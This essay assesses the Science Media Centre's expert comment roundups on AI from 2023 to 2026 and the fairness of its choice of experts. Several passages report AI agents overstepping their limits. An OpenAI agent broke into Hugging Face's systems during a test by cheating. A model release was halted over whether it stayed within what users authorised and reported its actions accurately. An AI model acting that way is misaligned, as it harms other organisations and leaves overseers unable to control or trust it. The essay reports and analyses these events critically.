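On 29 September 2026 the Science Media Centre collected comments on OpenAI's decision to halt the roll-out of a new model that had not met its safety threshold. The concerns were whether the model did only what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported its actions to them. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined these terms, so the contributors had to interpret them. Ali commented again, alongside Barez, Denis Newman-Griffis of the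 University of Sheffield and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London.

Barez, Newman-Griffis and Baronchelli welcomed the decision. Baronchelli found it "peculiar" that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the decision to halt, but it makes testing sound easier than it is. Engineers can measure brakes against a known standard, but Barez warned that no test can reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. He added that training a model to pass a test it once failed may leave the underlying fault in place. Baronchelli, drawing on his own research, said that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict. He conceded that the available information did not show how likely this particular model was to cause harm.

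The experts disagreed about slowing AI development. Tribe (2026) explains in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, a piece for New Zealand's Science Media Centre, that the heads of AI companies had recently called for international cooperation to slow it. Barez saw "real momentum" for a slowdown and wanted to plan how to use a pause. Newman-Griffis thought that slowing down "isn't the point" and that the more companies talked about it, the less changed. He wanted governments to lead on enforceable rules. Baronchelli wanted to slow the deployment of risky systems while research continued.

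These answers depend partly on whether companies can be trusted to restrain themselves. Barez feared that they might capture the regulation for their own benefit, even with outside evaluators, so he and Newman-Griffis were closer than their answers on slowing down suggest. There was some reason for their concern. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), both companies were asking for external checks while developing private oversight systems. Baronchelli's compromise of slower deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

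### The PHP flaws, October 2026

The Science Media Centre reported in its roundup on 22 October 2026 that websites around the world had gone offline that month because of security flaws in the web programming language PHP.

Soteris Demetriou of Imperial found the flaws "alarming, but not surprising". The faulty code was more than ten years old, and AI had made it practical to understand the weakness and build a working attack within days. Defenders had found it first, but the fix still had to reach millions of servers, many of them run by small teams or no longer maintained. Attackers could study the fix to work out how to break into servers that had not installed it. Organisations often take weeks or months to install fixes, so Demetriou wanted AI agents to help, provided that people could check what the agents had done. He asked for "faithful" explanations, which give the reasoning that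 actually led to an action rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. His own group works on methods for producing them. He acknowledged that these would not be enough, and also recommended older precautions, such as limiting what each part of a system can access.

Saira Ghafur, also of Imperial, said this mattered to hospitals because patient portals and booking tools often run on PHP. Ghafur warned that attacks were already under way, leaving only hours to install the fix.

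### A different tone from 2023?

The comments of 2026 are more concrete than those on the extinction-risk statement. In May 2023 Noel Sharkey saw no evidence of an existential threat, and Mhairi Aitken called such talk a distraction. In September 2026 Baronchelli described agents that ignore boundaries as "a real public safety risk", and Barez discussed how to organise a pause. But some contributors were still sceptical. Buckley and Card made fun of comparisons with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and Gkoutzis suspected that a company was using a warning to advertise its product. Some contributors had voiced similar suspicions in 2023.

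This isn't evidence that scientific opinion has shifted, because different people were answering questions about different events. A researcher who doubts that AI will cause human extinction can still worry about an agent that breaks into another company's computers. That researcher would have sounded calm in 2023 and concerned in 2026 without changing their mind.

### Claims that events have overtaken

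Mhairi Aitken's claim in 2023 that AI programs "do what they are programmed to do" looks much weaker after the Hugging Face break-in. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey defended something like it, telling Stokel-Walker that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. He was right that the agent had not invented its own goal. But Aitken had used the claim to reassure people, which works only if developers can predict how a system will pursue its goal, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to attack another company.

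Cohn wrote in 2023 that the models of the day could not reliably construct complex plans. That may well have been right, but it no longer describes the best models. Transformer reported in April 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. A simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended network, and one success doesn't prove reliability, but completing 32 dependent steps requires some ability to plan.

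In August 2025 Dalton wrote that GPT-5 "can't set its own goals or design its own experiments". The claim about experiments soon became outdated for newer systems. *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026) reported that by October 2026 researchers were using AI to plan and carry out entire studies. In July, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) had more cautiously listed experimental design among the ways agents might change science next. However, researchers who tried Anthropic's Claude Science told The Scientist that it needed to get better at critiquing data, for instance by weighing the quality of papers as well as counting how many support an idea.

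The verdict that GPT-5 was no step change is harder to classify. It still seems reasonable as a judgement of one release, and even Dalton, who reviewed GPT-5 most warmly on the page, called it incremental. Cohn's explanation has held up less well. He thought a modest advance was unsurprising because developers had run out of new real data and the web was filling up with AI-written text. That might have suggested slow progress, but GPT-5.5 followed within nine months. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to help him prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes a proof of around 17 million lines in Lean, a computer language for checking mathematics. The use of Lean partly supports Cohn's argument that language models would also need reliable symbolic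 reasoning, since Lean provides a strict form of it.

### Warnings that have held up

Christian Schroeder de Witt complained in 2023 that the safety debate had neglected cybersecurity and that malicious users were the real threat. His complaint has held up well. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems, and expected more models to have such abilities. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted the previous week's cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

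However, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) found that security specialists' views were more measured a month after the model's release. But that was in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, the PHP flaws and the attack on the ministry. The fear of an immediate wave of hacking was probably exaggerated, but the more modest warning that AI would help attackers was correct.

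Robert Trager's warning about voluntary regulation after Bletchley has also mostly held up. Three years later, Newman-Griffis and Barez were still asking for regulation and independent oversight. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a call that would hardly be needed if the existing arrangements were working. But OpenAI's decision to halt its release was voluntary and apparently a good one, and a law might not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began with a failure to isolate a test.

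### Claims that are still open

Nicole Wheeler's 2023 concern about biological attacks is still a warning about the future. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it applied its stricter biological safeguards to the thinking version as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Cohn's prediction that nobody will completely cure hallucination is also unresolved. Falling error rates are not enough to refute it, because that would take a model that never made things up.

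Cook's view that AGI is impossible has become harder to defend, but the disagreement is partly about definitions, and he did not say which ability a machine could never have. In 2026, AI agents escaped a test and ignored limits, which makes a loss of control easier to imagine than it was in 2023. These events did not show how such a loss would kill everyone, which Nello Cristianini had asked the signatories to explain. Part of the answer may depend on how far AI can improve itself. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a letter that Burnham read out to MPs, in which the AI Security Institute wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

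## Is the SMC's choice of experts fair?

The SMC had critics long before it covered AI, most of them people who follow GM crops, embryo research or medicine. They object that the centre favours establishment and industry views, that funders or undeclared interests influence what it sends out, and that journalists use its ready-made quotes in place of reporting. Nobody seems to have published similar criticism of the AI roundups, but the lists of people quoted in them allow a rough test.

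### Establishment and industry views

In his Nature column *Two nations divided by a common purpose* (2012), the science policy writer Colin Macilwain looked at the SMC's sponsors, which included BP, Coca-Cola, Monsanto and Nature's own publisher, but no environmental group or trade union. He also thought the centre took a narrow view of risk, in which the person to ask about the dangers of nuclear power is a nuclear engineer. Fox explained that the founders had set out to match the public relations skills of campaign groups. In a comment under the column, she added that her staff were as happy killing stories as generating coverage. Her comment answers the charge that the centre is promotional, but not that its view of risk is narrow, because a nuclear engineer can also kill a story about nuclear risk.

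GM crops have caused the longest quarrel. U.S. Right to Know's *Science Media Centre promotes corporate views of science* lists BASF, Bayer and DuPont among past and present funders and says the centre often defends its funders' products. Wilce (2014), in *Science Media Centre Spins Pro-GMO Line*, complains that the SMC helped launch a government-commissioned report in favour of GM crops, which the BBC and The Independent then covered uncritically. In *Does the UK model help journalists?*, a 2013 debate in the Columbia Journalism Review, Fox clashed over a GM briefing with Connie St. Louis, who ran a science journalism course at City University London. St. Louis called the briefing biased and said Monsanto had funded it, but offered no document to support that claim. Fox replied that the SMC had never run a briefing in return for Monsanto's sponsorship. This denial did not cover general donations,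 which Monsanto had made to the centre.

Fox said the SMC would not trawl universities for climate sceptics or "plant scientists who take issue with GM", and was not always the best place to find outliers. SourceWatch's *Science Media Centre*, a critical wiki entry, says the centre once promised reporters both an anti-GM and a pro-GM scientist. Fox and SourceWatch largely agree that the SMC doesn't seek out outliers, but disagree about whether it should. Leaving outliers out makes sense when the evidence is strong and lopsided, as it is on whether the climate is warming. It is a poor way to choose experts on extinction risk from AI, where the evidence is thin and some of the most cited researchers are among the most alarmed.

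Tatalović (2014), in *UK’s Science Media Centre lambasted for pushing corporate science*, reported counts that David Miller, a sociologist at the University of Bath, gave at a conference. Miller found that about 20 of the 100 people the SMC quoted most were not scientists, but lobbied for industry groups or ran them. He counted as scientists people with a PhD and a job at a research institution or leading learned society. Fox replied that such non-scientists were a small minority of the 3,000 experts in the database, and that the SMC used them to speak for the scientific community, not to assess new studies. She and Miller could both be right, since she was describing the whole database and he counted only the people quoted most.

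Miller found evidence that the SMC favoured subjects with corporate money behind them, but none that it favoured any particular funder. Fox said it simply followed the headlines. An older tally, circulated with *Science Media Centre Accused of Pro-Nuclear Bias* (Rowell, 2008), had over 40 items on genetics and about four on climate. Headlines can't fully explain that gap, because newspapers wrote a lot about climate change in those years.

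Some critics trace the bias to Fox personally. *Rotten to the corp* (Robinson and Matthews, 2003) ties the SMC to the network around Living Marxism, a magazine Fox used to write for, and accuses that network of infiltrating science communication to promote biotechnology. Such an association is weak evidence about which experts the SMC picks.

### The hybrid embryo campaign

In December 2006 the government proposed to ban research on human-animal hybrid embryos, which some scientists wanted as a source of stem cells because human eggs were scarce. The Science Media Centre's *stem cell scientists seize the media agenda on human-animal embryos* describes how an MP and a stem cell researcher spotted the plan in a white paper and the SMC arranged a press briefing over Christmas. In an article for the Progress Educational Trust, the centre acknowledged that some scientists doubted whether they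 should join a row that had become more about politics and religion than science. They joined, and in 2008 MPs voted to allow the research.

*UK National Newspaper Coverage of Hybrid Embryos*, by Williams, Gajevic and colleagues, counted the sources that newspapers quoted between 2006 and 2008. About 53 per cent supported the research and 34 per cent opposed it. Among scientists and funding bodies, 177 were in favour, eight neutral and three against. The Cardiff team saw little open disagreement among scientists, so the near-unanimity may have been real. But nine of the 12 doctors quoted were against the research. Although the number is small, it suggests that a wider search would have found more medically qualified opponents.

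In *Selling science* (2013), Williams and Gajevic added 16 interviews with reporters, press officers and other sources. They concluded that such campaigns can unintentionally damage the independence of the media and the openness of scientific debate. Williams also told Tatalović that scientists might keep their doubts to themselves to preserve a united front.

The AI roundups don't look like a campaign of this sort. Contributors to the same roundup contradict each other, as Simperl and Faisal did over what the Bletchley Declaration emphasised.

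### Chronic fatigue syndrome and declared interests

The PACE trial, published in The Lancet in 2011, concluded that a talking therapy and gradually increasing exercise helped people with chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as ME. Patients and some outside scientists objected that the investigators had loosened their criteria for recovery. In 2021 NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the NHS, stopped recommending the exercise programme. Critics accuse the SMC of taking the investigators' side and helping to vilify patients. In the debate with St. Louis, Fox cited the SMC's work exposing the harassment of researchers as an example of original journalism. The harassment was a legitimate story whatever the merits of the trial, but it had no bearing on the dispute over methods. Many of the trial's early critics were patients, and the SMC does not look for comment outside science.

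Fox's *Inconvenient truths* reports that scientists were among those who criticised the SMC after it held press conferences on another chronic fatigue trial and on a study suggesting there was slightly more time to cut emissions. This counts a little against the view that the SMC only protects established opinion.

The clearest dispute about conflicts of interest concerns food. In 2023 the Guardian reported that three of the five scientists on an SMC panel about ultra-processed food had links to its manufacturers, through research money or posts at organisations the companies funded. The SMC had passed the scientists' declarations on to journalists, but the news stories left them out. Fox told Tatalović that, in general, journalists have the main responsibility for exposing such conflicts.

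### Ready-made quotes

St. Louis also supplied the best available estimate of how often the quotes get into print. She studied 12 national newspapers in 2011 and 2012 and found that the press had picked up more than half of the SMC's expert reactions. Of the stories that used them, 23 per cent had quotes only from the SMC. The rest also quoted someone else, and about a third of those outside views opposed the SMC's experts. Among stories based on SMC briefings, 60 per cent had no outside source. Tatalović reported these figures from a small study that St. Louis had not yet published, and they predate the AI roundups by a decade.

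It is harder to show that the SMC causes weak reporting. St. Louis said The Australian had dismissed its science reporter because general reporters could rely on the Australian centre's press releases, but according to an editor's note under the debate, the reporter denied having said so. Williams and Gajevic describe newsrooms with fewer science reporters, each with more work, which would create demand for ready-made quotes even without the SMC. Some people who study journalism admire the SMC. In a Reuters Institute podcast (2022), the institute's director, Rasmus Nielsen, called Fox's memoir *Beyond the Hype* "engaging, illuminating and important".

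### Who speaks about AI?

The table counts contributors to four of the AI roundups by the position the SMC lists for them. For the halted OpenAI release, it counts only the first four people on the page.

| Roundup | People | Universities and research institutes | Companies | Professional bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
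| GPT-5, August 2025 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Halted OpenAI release, September 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Thirty-one people made those 36 appearances. Cohn appears three times, and Rogoyski, Cristianini and Ali twice each. Cohn's total rises to five if the pages on Sunak's speech and DeepSeek are included. Judging by job titles, about 21 of the 31 work in computing, AI or robotics, and five in ethics or governance.

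The charge of industry bias has little support here. None of the 31 experts worked for a leading AI developer, although Will Cavendish of Arup had once advised DeepMind. The SMC's rules don't require this, since it welcomes experts from industry in its guidance on interests. The lists avoid an obvious conflict of interest but leave out the people who know the newest models best.

Macilwain's complaint that the SMC's range of experts is too narrow is better supported. Pandemic and nuclear experts signed the extinction-risk statement, but the SMC's ten commenters included neither. Macilwain might have expected the AI researchers it quoted to protect their own industry, but they did not, and several were more critical of the technology companies than of the technology.

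Eight of the 17 contributors on the Bletchley page came from three universities: three each from King's and Imperial, and two from Leeds. Energetic press offices probably explain this better than any preference for a point of view. The Science Media Centre also quoted Stephanie Baxter, head of policy at the Institution of Engineering and Technology, although it generally turns down heads of policy. Baxter, Cavendish and Rashik Parmar of BCS are the sort of people Miller was counting, leaders or policy staff who speak for an organisation. They are three of the 17, not far from Miller's one in five.

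Two of the ten people on the extinction-risk page and five of the 17 on the Bletchley page sent no declaration of interests. The five on the Bletchley page were three of the four contributors from outside universities and two of the 13 academics. The declarations from the two pages included two company ties, both easy to assess. Stuart Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI, and Michael Huth of Imperial co-founded a start-up called Xayn, which he had also mentioned in his comment. All five contributors on the GPT-5 page sent a declaration.

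### Jeff Dalton's two jobs

A complete declaration of interests can still be easy to miss. The Science Media Centre introduced Jeff Dalton as a Chancellor's Fellow at the University of Edinburgh. His declaration, at the foot of the page, gives his current job as head of AI and chief scientist at Valence, which makes AI coaching chatbots for businesses. It also lists research awards from Amazon, Google, Bloomberg and Apple, and past work for Google and Twitter.

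Dalton's comment, the most positive on the page, urged Britain to give NHS and government staff something like the access to GPT-5 that American federal workers had received, "or risk falling behind". As an executive at a company that sells chatbots to employers, he has a general interest in employers trusting chatbots. That doesn't make his advice wrong, and nothing suggests that his job shaped it. He disclosed everything, and the SMC lets contributors choose their affiliation. But a reporter who copied his name and title along with the quote would have presented an AI executive as a university researcher. Putting both jobs in the introductory line would easily fix this.

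### The missing signatories

None of the ten people who commented on the extinction-risk statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is among its first 50 signatories, and none mentions having signed it. Signatories based in Britain were easy to find, since those 50 include Atoosa Kasirzadeh of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, where Mhairi Aitken also worked, and David Silver of University College London and Google DeepMind.

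The SMC can reasonably reply that a roundup is not a poll, and that the signatories had already been heard, since their statement was the news. It also asks outsiders to comment on new papers. But a paper usually has only a handful of authors, which leaves plenty of independent researchers who might agree with them. In this case, many of the experts who agreed most with the statement had already signed it. Asking only the rest was bound to produce a more sceptical roundup, even if the SMC chose them without regard to their opinions.

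By November the SMC was quoting people who worked on severe AI risks, including Armstrong, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Robert Trager. Perhaps it had asked some of them in May but they were busy.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers explained their worries in their own words. Only 3 per cent were most worried about existential risk, which did not make the top ten concerns. The SMC's ten commenters broadly fit this pattern, since most were more worried about other harms, such as biased systems, fake content or deliberate misuse.

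In an earlier survey, in 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers who took part estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. On the SMC's page, only Martyn Thomas sounded like that minority, suggesting that if humanity's life was about to end, people might help each other "to enjoy what is left".

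The wording of the 2023 survey is disputed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, and he declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 10 per cent for one version and 5 per cent for the others. This shows that the exact phrasing mattered little, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions asked about extinction or something like it.

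The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Maria Liakata and Carissa Véliz took roughly this position. But Noel Sharkey's claim that there is no existential threat would have put him well below the median.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also shows how much survey answers depend on who takes part. The organisers asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the 2023 question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. They attributed the difference from the 2023 result partly to self-selection. An SMC page has the same weakness, and it quotes far fewer people.

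### How the questions steer the answers

Readers can see the SMC's questions only when a contributor answers under them. In September 2026, the Science Media Centre page on OpenAI's halted release showed four in Fazl Barez's comment. One asked whether companies and governments should consider slowing AI development, "or is there too much dystopian narrative?" The question presents these as alternatives, but someone might think that films have distorted the debate and still want a slowdown, or reject both ideas. The wording also associates support for a slowdown with science fiction. Another question, "Do you welcome this move by OpenAI?", favours a yes.

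The experts could still answer in their own terms. Barez ignored the part about dystopia, and Denis Newman-Griffis called for regulation instead of picking a side. The SMC's 2023 questions may have influenced the answers more. In one, it asked whether current technology posed an existential risk, but the statement contained no claim about current technology. Contributors who replied that the models of the day were unreliable therefore addressed the SMC's question better than they addressed the signatories' claim.

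New Zealand's centre asked experts about a slowdown two weeks before the London centre did. According to Tribe, it asked whether a global agreement was achievable, how one would work and what the precedents were. These questions skip whether slowing down is a good idea, so they have a slant of their own, but they drew more practical answers. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington compared the Paris climate agreement with the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which had succeeded because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals. Printing the questions at the top of every roundup would let readers judge the wording.

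### London's rules and New Zealand's

The two centres' written policies for choosing experts are much the same. Both centres want peer-reviewed publications and a good track record, and both say they don't select people for their opinions. The Science Media Centre New Zealand also asks that experts be active contributors to their field, and says it does not put spokespeople ahead of subject experts. A strict reading would have made it harder to include Baxter.

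The bigger difference is in how the two centres handle problems with experts. In New Zealand, an advisory group makes the final decision if anyone questions a person's expertise, and advises on what to do when an expert has failed to declare a significant conflict of interest. The London Science Media Centre's answers to journalists include no such procedure for disputed experts. According to those answers, staff make editorial decisions and consult trustees and advisers where needed. Neither policy explains how to choose experts when researchers disagree about whose expertise counts, as they usually do with forecasts about AI.

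New Zealand's Science Media Centre has also faced accusations of bias. It had published harsh comments on a paper that criticised regulators' checks on a new kind of GM crop. In *New Zealand Science Media Centre exposed for censorship* (2013), GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, cited a newspaper investigation into the centre's use of scientific opinion and argued that the centre had used opinion selectively and broken its own terms of reference.
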